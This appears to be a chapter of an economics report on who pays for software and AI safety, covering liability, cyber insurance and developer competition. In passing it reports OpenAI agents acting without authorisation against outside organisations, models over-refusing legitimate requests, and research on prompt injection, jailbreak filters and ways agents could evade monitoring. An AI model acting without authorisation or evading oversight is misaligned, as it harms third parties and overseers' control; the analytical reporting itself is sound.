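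There is little sign that shoppers punish retailers for careless security, although lawmakers had hoped they would. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, in a breach that a journalist revealed in September 2014. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen most where Lowe's was close. They studied debit-card purchases over 20 weeks and found no difference in sales or visits.

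The study's data could still have missed a financially significant loss. The margin of error on sales was about plus or minus 18%. The estimate for visits is tighter and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot's revenue that year was about $83 billion, so even a 2% fall lasting a year would have cost it $1.7 billion in sales, enough to pay for a great deal of security. The study makes a large boycott implausible, but it doesn't show that customers had no influence.

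### Why software companies rarely pay

Most software licences disclaim the vendor's responsibility for losses caused by flaws. Suppose 10 million people pay $50 each for a program, and one flaw costs each of them $100. The losses come to $1 billion, twice the vendor's revenue from the program. A vendor that accepted responsibility would have to raise its price, and customers who can't judge security would probably buy the cheaper program from a rival that didn't.

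Courts have often sided with vendors, and Lawfare's *Bad Code* discusses decisions in which judges interpreted licence agreements against the user. Anderson describes another way vendors avoid blame. Some software companies charge a substantial fee to install an upgrade, so most customers install it themselves to save money, and lose much of their ability to sue if it damages their files.

Moore opposes making vendors liable for every flaw. He expects they would write less new software, and that volunteers would stop contributing to free projects if a mistake could bring a lawsuit years later. Even careful companies ship flaws, and Microsoft greatly improved its products without any threat of liability. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, agrees that vendors should not carry the whole cost. But he points out that the owner of the attacked network carries all of it now,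 and he wants the parties to share it.

How they should share it depends partly on the users, because a patch does nothing until users install it. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares making the vendor pay for users' losses, making the vendor pay users' costs of installing patches, and having the government set a security standard. The best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that use a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. The table gives the paper's results for the long run, when vendors have time to write safer software.

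| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can increase both security investment and overall welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best for this kind of liability | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Loses to part-payment for patching, unless patching is expensive |

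Paying people to install patches can make sense because each user who patches also protects the others. If AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws that nobody else knows about, the right-hand column will become the more relevant one, and the case for relying on standards alone will weaken.

*Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) shows how full liability can lead a vendor to do the wrong kind of security work. In the model, the vendor can spend money on preventing attacks or on finding flaws later, before criminals do. When the vendor announces a flaw, expert users can take precautions at their own expense.

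Suppose an attack is certain and would cost users $12 million, or $2 million if they patch first. Patching takes $5 million worth of their staff's time. A vendor liable for all the damage, but not for the cost of patching, saves $10 million by finding the flaw before the attacker does. Society saves only $5 million, because users spend the other $5 million on patching. The vendor will therefore spend too much on finding flaws and, because it expects to catch them later, too little on preventing them.

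If the vendor had to pay only half the damage, finding the flaw would save it $5 million, the same amount it would save society. But the vendor would then have even less reason to prevent flaws. Lam proposes combining partial liability with a standard that sets the right level of prevention. Full liability would also work if it covered the users' $5 million, but courts very rarely compensate people for the time they spent on patches.

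Lam assumes that regulators can identify the right standard, knowledge that the rule in the first table also needed. The model also leaves out prices, so it is little help in judging whether liability would make software too expensive. Real users take fewer precautions than they could. Lam mentions ChoicePoint, a data broker that offered free credit monitoring and insurance to people whose details criminals had obtained. More than 90% of those people didn't accept the offer.

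### Europe makes software a product

The European Union is introducing both standards and liability. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices, from toys to operating systems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. They must give more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

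The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €1 billion in sales could pay €25 million. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but some more sensitive products, such as certain firewalls, need an outside assessor. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties.

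The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so someone harmed by a defect has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. A missing security update can count as a defect, and companies can't use a licence to exclude their liability.

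The directive covers death, injury, damaged property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover a company's lost business, so an airline could not use it to recover the cost of cancelled flights. This looks a little like Lam's combination of a standard and partial liability, although lawmakers limited liability by type of damage and did not try to match the vendor's incentives to society's. The Cyber Resilience Act will probably change what vendors do more than the directive will, because most losses from cyberattacks are financial.

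The United States has nothing equivalent. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass a law. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign of agreement on whether to base liability on defective products or on negligence, which software to cover, or who should set the standard. The federal government required its own suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 the White House dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide.

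American companies face state data breach laws. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies whose poor security it considers unfair to consumers, and listed companies must disclose important security incidents to investors. Most of these duties fall on the organisation that lost the data, even when the flaw was in software it bought.

### Insurers as regulators

An insurer can also act as a private regulator by refusing to cover careless companies or charging them more. It pays when a client is breached, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work.

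In the running example, spending $1.24 million on security cuts the firm's expected loss by $2.76 million. An insurer that can observe this spending would lower the firm's premium by the same $2.76 million, so the firm would still spend the money. An insurer that can't observe it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm would then save $1.24 million by not spending on security.

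For a long time insurers were closer to the second case. Moore reports that they based premiums on features such as a firm's size and had little data on past claims. Hardly anyone bought the insurance. A cautious 2002 forecast put the world market at $2.5 billion by 2005, but by 2008 it was only a fifth of that. The market has since grown to about $15 billion a year.

Around 2020 and 2021, ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, made cyber policies unprofitable for many insurers. Insurers became much stricter in response. They began to ask for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many also wanted backups that an attacker could not reach, and monitoring software like CrowdStrike's on every computer. Some now scan their customers' systems from the outside.

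Claims data give some support to these demands. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were more than five times less likely to suffer an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and they had to use it everywhere to get that benefit.

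Careful companies do many things well at once, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of each precaution. It also can't show whether insurers caused companies to adopt the precautions, because a company may have hardened its systems years before an insurer asked. To find out, researchers would have to follow companies before and after their insurer introduced a requirement, and compare them with similar companies whose insurer did not.

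Another weakness of questionnaires is that applicants can get the answers wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that checks answers only after a claim can avoid a bad risk, but the check comes too late to prevent the break-in.

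Insurance also depends on who bears the losses under the law. If outsiders bear $30 million of the damage and can't sue, the firm has no reason to insure against that damage, and the insurer has no reason to require the firm to protect them. Moore makes this point about internet providers, which didn't need insurance for infected customers because nobody could make the providers pay.

The biggest limit on cyber insurance is that one attack can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same software and a single flaw brings them all down, it usually pays nothing, but one year in a hundred it owes $1 billion. The insurer must then hold far more money in reserve,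 so it charges higher premiums.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a mild version of this. Parametrix, a company that models such risks, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of that loss.

Insurers limit their exposure with exclusions. The American and British governments blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack of 2017, and several insurers refused to cover the drug company Merck's losses of about $1.4 billion under its property policies, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Insurance can therefore encourage companies to take everyday precautions, but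 it does much less to address rare events that would harm everyone at once.

### Do rules just buy paperwork?

Moore calls security driven by compliance "at best a qualified failure". American banking regulators, for example, require a written security programme and procedures for managing risk, but avoid naming particular technologies. Such rules don't go out of date quickly, and an inspector can easily check that the documents exist. But a bank with an excellent written programme can still leave a server without updates for a year.

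Managers may also care more about blame than about attacks. Anderson expects them to buy just enough security to avoid blame for a disaster, and he suspects that well-known consultancies win contracts partly because hiring them spreads the responsibility. The British banks' security modules fit this description, and so does some encryption. Many breach laws don't require a company to report the loss of encrypted data, and Murciano-Goroff cites research showing that hospitals in states with this exemption encrypted more. Yet Kesari found less identity theft where the law covered encrypted data too.

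The weak point in this argument is that security might have been even worse without the rules. Some rules have clearly changed more than what companies file. Counterfeit fraud fell at shops that installed chip readers, and companies in California updated their servers a little sooner. The American refund rule required no particular technology, but it gave banks a reason to look for the cheapest protection that worked.

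Requiring companies to keep security records can also make liability more effective. In several British cash-machine cases, lawyers for people accused of theft demanded the bank's security manuals and audit reports. The banks refused to produce them or backed down, and the prosecutions failed. A victim trying to prove that a company was careless needs the same kind of records, and a company required to keep them has fewer excuses for not having them.

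The Cyber Resilience Act requires a lot of paperwork, including a written risk assessment for every product. But it also requires five years of free updates, and customers will notice if those don't arrive. Murciano-Goroff's method would also work for testing whether the Act improves protection. If, after December 2027, products sold in Europe start to receive fixes sooner and similar products sold only elsewhere do not, the Act will have provided some protection.

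## Which parts of AI safety will customers pay for?

A company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to pay for protection against leaks, and much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. The table sorts the main kinds of AI safety engineering by who suffers when they fail.

| Kind of work | Who suffers if it fails | What it can cost the customer |
|---|---|---|
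| Training on human feedback | Mostly the user | Some skill at other tasks |
| Resistance to planted instructions | The customer, and people whose data it holds | Blocked tasks, higher running costs |
| Reliability of agents | The customer, sometimes outsiders | Slower work, pauses for approval |
| Privacy | The customer | Little, though it makes misuse harder to spot |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | Almost entirely outsiders | Refused questions, stored data |
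| Research on models that pursue unintended goals | Outsiders, and customers who use agents | Closer monitoring, less independent agents |

### Training on human feedback

InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, was an early commercial use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text, so a customer who asked for a summary might get a list of similar requests. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained the first to write answers that the second would rank highly. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the largest version, the extra training took under 2% of the computing power used to train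 GPT-3.

Training InstructGPT to follow instructions helped users more than it helped other people. The model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when users asked for a respectful answer, but more than GPT-3 when they asked for a toxic one. A more obedient model protects its user, but it protects other people only if the user's instructions are harmless.

Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it agreed with users too readily. But customers don't seem to want more flattery. In an experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people rated a more sycophantic model 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because companies have already tuned their models to the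 amount of flattery users like. That amount may still be more than is good for users.

### Agents that obey strangers

An AI agent that reads a web page or an email can mistake text in it for instructions from its owner. In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an employee an email, even if no one clicked on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers harmed by it. Any losses would have fallen on businesses that paid for Copilot, so ordinary demand should support this kind of safety.

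Developers advertise their agents' resistance to planted instructions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its browser agent followed such instructions in 23.6% of tests without new defences and 11.2% with them. A rate of 11.2% is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account, but few companies would publish it unless they thought customers cared.

Reliability is even easier to sell. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 98% of the time. Even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for that improvement.

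Other companies sell protection for AI systems separately. Their products, often called guardrails, check what goes into and comes out of a model, and block suspected attacks or leaks. Security vendors have bought many of the start-ups that make them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Check Point bought Lakera. F5, which sells equipment for managing network traffic, paid $180 million for CalypsoAI. The market for protecting AI systems is still small, so these purchases are better evidence of what vendors expect to sell than of what customers already buy. A vendor may also buy a guardrail so that it can include one in the bundle of products it sells.

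Buyers of guardrails face a lemons problem, because they can't easily tell which products work. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed attacks, and real attackers adjust their methods when they fail.

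Companies can also pay outsiders to test or certify their AI systems. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold such services in the UK and employed about 12,600 people, but only 84 of the firms specialised in AI. Some of the demand is for certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which attests that a company has procedures for managing AI. A certified developer could still sell an unsafe product, such as an agent that follows instructions in emails from strangers.

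### Customers want privacy from the safety team too

In June 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to make six choices each between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how they handled conversations. Someone who would pay $3 more a month for a feature, but not $4 more, values it at between $3 and $4 a month. On average, respondents valued the features at the following monthly amounts.

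| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| Answers contain no sponsored content | $6.46 |
| The company does not train models on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24. These figures come from choices on a questionnaire, and only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so many could not have acted on the preference. Zou, who works for the company Profound, treats the figures as relative values, not market prices.

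The ranking is awkward for developers because the feature that customers value most would remove human review. Reviewers help developers find out whether a suspicious conversation is an attack, which helps protect everybody else.

Anthropic faced a similar conflict with businesses, some of which had agreements that it would store none of their data. It announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that from 9 June 2026 it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days whenever anyone used its most capable models, including Fable. Anthropic introduced the rule to help it detect misuse, but for a bank or a hospital it meant that sensitive records would be stored on another company's computers.

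Sales data suggest that the rule hurt Anthropic, though they can't show by how much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published accounts at the time, so analysts relied on evidence such as payments through Ramp, a corporate credit card company (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American businesses, with technology companies overrepresented. In July, almost 44% of these businesses were paying Anthropic and almost 40% were paying OpenAI, but OpenAI was growing faster (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed Fable's price and data-retention rules, and also praised OpenAI's new model. He attributed the rules to regulators, whereas Anthropic describes them as part of its own safety work.

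Anthropic then changed the safeguard. Under a system it announced in September, customers store the conversations under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic runs the software that looks for misuse. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (Anthropic, 2026) says that more than 100 customers helped develop the system, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. Comcast's security chief said that "safety matters as much to us as model capability", and Wells Fargo's said that the bank had helped shape the safeguards. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but the companies did put staff time into the project.

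This is the clearest case so far of paying customers directing AI safety engineering. Anthropic kept its monitoring, but customers got a version that was easier for them to accept. The new version may be weaker against misuse by people who work for the customer. Stripe's head of security said that Stripe's own controls would determine who could see and review the logs, which could slow an investigation into such misuse.

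### Refusals

Safeguards against weapons misuse inconvenience customers when they block legitimate questions. In early 2025 Anthropic published filters that reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4% in its tests. The filters refused an extra 38 of every 10,000 ordinary requests and added about 24% to the computing needed for each answer. A version published a year later refused only 5 in 10,000 and needed much less computing to run. Paying customers would have noticed both improvements, even though the filters were meant to protect other people.

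When Anthropic released Fable in 2026, customers complained that it refused too often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that updated models would trigger 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. OpenAI warned customers in the same week that safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

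Customers can't tell whether a drop in refusals made the model less safe. Suppose a filter screens a million biology questions, ten of them from would-be attackers, and blocks nine of those ten along with 10,000 harmless ones. The developer then cuts the number of blocked questions by 85%, to about 1,500. Customers would be equally pleased whether the filter still blocks the nine attackers, which would make it a better filter, or only five, which would mean the developer had mostly just loosened it.

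### What buyers say they want

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026 about how their companies choose AI suppliers. The figures below, which have a margin of error of about four points, are for the 500 managers at companies with at least 5,000 employees.

| Factor | Call it very important |
|---|---|
| Accurate, high-quality answers | 78% |
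| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% |
| Legal, risk and compliance requirements | 73% |
| Total cost | 52% |

Among large companies that had recently changed their AI set-up, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, 49% gave quality, and 22% gave lower cost.

All three leading factors protect the buyer, and the third is partly a response to law. A manager who ranks "security" highly is probably thinking of the company's own files, and may have no view on whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon. Managers may also understate in polls how much cost matters to them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies alarmed by their AI bills, including one that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

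Trust seems to bring in customers without raising the price they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that did various jobs. A one-unit rise in the study's measure of trust multiplied the odds of paying anything each month by 1.52, enough to raise a 50% chance to 60%. Among those who would pay, trust had no clear effect on the amount. A developer that wants to recover the cost of safety work should therefore expect to do so by selling more subscriptions. That favours large developers, which can spread the cost over more customers, as Microsoft did with Trustworthy Computing.

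People show more interest in protecting others when they answer as citizens. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that aimed at safety than one with the alternative aim, and the effect was largest for AI in warfare, at 13.7 points. Putting technology companies in charge made a policy about three points less popular. Choosing a policy in a survey costs nothing, so the result can't be compared directly with what people pay, but it is consistent with a public that wants protection from AI and doesn't expect to pay for it through a subscription.

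### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department, an Anthropic customer, demanded fewer safeguards in February 2026. It wanted unrestricted use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, end its federal contracts and bar companies that worked with the government from working with it. Anthropic refused because it would not allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI made a deal with the department instead.

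The limits protected people who were not party to the contract, so the buyer had little reason to pay for them. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, just over 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The label was a much bigger threat than losing the contract, because it could drive away private customers who didn't object to the limits.

Consumers reacted the opposite way. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted ChatGPT about four times as often as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and the app reached the top of Apple's American chart. Claude's revenue from in-app purchases also grew by at least a quarter on each day, so some of the new users were paying.

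ChatGPT lost far fewer users than those percentages suggest. Its American daily users fell by 13% that Saturday, but much of the fall was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work. A few days later, it had only 2% fewer American daily users than in the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

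ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by 31 May, when Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) mentions a boycott campaign that claims four million supporters, but also notes that ChatGPT had started to show advertisements. Claude was also growing quickly for other reasons.

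The reaction may still have influenced OpenAI. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted rushing the announcement and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. So some consumers will act on behalf of outsiders when the issue is easy to understand and a rival app is quick to download, but few technical safeguards will ever get that much attention.

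### When OpenAI's agents misbehaved

Later in 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. The best known involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models.

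Officials reacted quickly. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

It is hard to tell from the available figures how customers reacted to the incidents. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October to a new peak, which rules out a general retreat from AI. But that total covers all suppliers, so some customers could have left OpenAI for a rival without affecting it. OpenAI had also just released Astra, which gave customers a reason to stay or join despite the incidents. The figures therefore leave open whether OpenAI lost business it would otherwise have won.

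There are two good reasons to expect a weak response. The agents harmed organisations that were not using them, so most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Customers may also have thought any developer's agents could do the same. Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agent" because it draws attention away from the decisions of the company's managers. The phrase could also affect demand, since buyers who blame the technology rather than the managers have no reason to change supplier.

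Incidents like these should increase demand for tools that monitor agents and restrict what they can access. A customer can install such a tool on its own systems and keep the benefit for itself. Research into why a model pursues goals that nobody gave it remains harder to sell.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) advertises the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic also tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These aims would conflict much less if customers paid for all the safety work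 the company wanted to do.

The filing also describes one precaution, Fable's data-retention rules, as a commercial problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects those rules with a third quarter in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal business. Companies can be sued over misleading prospectuses, so an admission that a safeguard annoyed customers is fairly credible. It is weaker evidence about the size of the loss, because prospectuses list almost anything that could go wrong.

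Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, argues that Anthropic's focus on safety helps it win over big companies. But Claude is also unusually popular with programmers. Zou found that it was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall. A business that buys Claude to write software may get Anthropic's safety work without having asked for it.

### Can buyers see safety?

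A customer can test some kinds of safety itself. For example, it can send its agent a few hundred emails with planted instructions and count how many the agent obeys. Rare failures are much harder to catch. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious mistake, the customer can be 95% sure only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, an agent that does 100,000 tasks a year would make about 300 serious mistakes.

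For anything rarer, buyers depend on what the developer publishes. Most developers release a new model with a system card, which describes the safety tests they ran and the results. The cards are long, and each company picks its own tests, so buyers can't easily compare models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the equivalent document only weeks later. British politicians complained, but customers don't seem to have waited for the document.

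Ratings are easier to use, but they can be too broad to answer a customer's specific question. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades combine many factors, including companies' whistleblowing policies and their plans for controlling far more capable AI. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will leak patient records would learn little from them.

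People who use a model form an opinion of its maker. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust Anthropic may be more likely to choose it. In either case, users can't tell from everyday answers how well the safeguards against weapons work.

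The newest approach is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR and three other organisations. These agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

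The developers still decide whom to let in, just as vendors chose their own laboratories under the Common Criteria. But METR has published criticism of companies that gave it access. It said that Anthropic had understated, in a risk report published in August, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also reported that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Customers could not have discovered that gap by testing the finished product. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

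## Does competition between AI developers raise or lower safety investment?

Competition can raise or lower safety investment. It gives a travel agency a reason to pay for a safer model, since the agency can lose customers to another if its chatbot gives bad legal advice. But it also gives an AI developer a reason to skip three extra months of testing, during which a rival could take its lead. Economists have modelled both pressures, mostly in separate papers, and their conclusions depend heavily on which one they studied.

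### Competing travel agencies

Tsoy makes the more hopeful case. One developer sells access to its model to several agencies that compete for the same travellers. The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to add.
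4. The agencies decide how many bookings to sell, which determines the prices.

Safety training here means collecting examples of how the AI model should behave and training it on them. Each agency's cost per booking includes b/n^β for accidents, where n is the number of examples, b measures how much accidents hurt the agency, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as n grows. If β is 1, doubling the number of examples halves the accident cost. One of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions has the same form. The developer's examples fit an agency's business less well than the agency's own, so they help less. In one case the economic model allows, 10,000 of the developer's examples do as much good as 100 of the agency's.

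An agency adds examples until the total reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A is the profit the agency loses for each dollar added to its cost per booking. If β is 1, the total is the square root of bA/λ, so an agency that pays $1 per example and would lose $1 million to accidents with a barely trained model wants 1,000 examples. If fines or angry customers make accidents four times as expensive, it wants 2,000.

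Competition raises A. An agency with lower costs can sell more bookings, including some taken from other agencies. The agency gains from the bookings it takes but the industry as a whole doesn't, so each agency invests more than it would if they all agreed on a level. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose bookings are moderately close substitutes, with each agency's investment set at 100 when two compete.

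| Agencies | What each chooses | Best for the industry's profits | Best if travellers' gains count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

When there are ten agencies, each invests twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. But each invests a third less than an agency with only one rival, because it sells fewer bookings and has less to protect. So competition raises safety investment above what a cartel would choose, but adding competitors lowers what each agency spends. The last column includes what travellers gain from lower prices but not the harm they suffer from bad advice.

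The developer's training helps every agency at once, but the developer tends to invest too little because it negotiates each fee separately and receives only part of what each agency gains. If the agencies pay by subscription and both sides bargain equally well, the developer might collect only a quarter of the examples that would be best for everyone together. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but each fee covers only the benefit to the agency paying it. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, they make up the difference and safety doesn't suffer, but they waste money by each paying for work that the developer could have done once.

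Tsoy also sketches a case with several competing developers, in which the agencies get lower fees but neither they nor the developers change their safety investment. This result offers limited reassurance because no developer in Tsoy's model can get ahead by neglecting safety. Safety training costs money but never delays an AI system or makes it less useful. The accidents in the model are also everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

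### Racing for a prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) starts from the opposite assumption, that safety takes time. It models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster leaves every team with 0. The variable e, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to another.

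If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the result depends on enmity as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by dropping below 0.2, which gives it a payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.2 (a 40% chance of safety times 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by letting it win but almost 0.3 by overtaking.

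In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At full enmity, when each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Later work usually starts from this model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for example, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

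*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that compete for profits rather than for control of the world. Two firms each decide whether to release a new product now or test it first. Suppose that each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns $100 million a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm $250 million before it can withdraw the product. Testing takes one period and finds every problem. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps 60% of the market after its rival arrives. Because the products are built in similar ways, the chance that both are safe is 59.5%, compared with 49% if their risks were independent. The table shows expected profits over two periods in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

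| | B releases now | B tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 37.8, 37.8 | 41.2, 34.3 |
| **A tests first** | 34.3, 41.2 | 40.3, 40.3 |

Both firms would do better if both tested, but each earns more by releasing early whatever the other does. If the first firm to release kept only 54% of the market, both would test. The products' similarity also matters, because a head start is worth most when both products turn out to be safe and the firms must share the market. If the risks were unrelated, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

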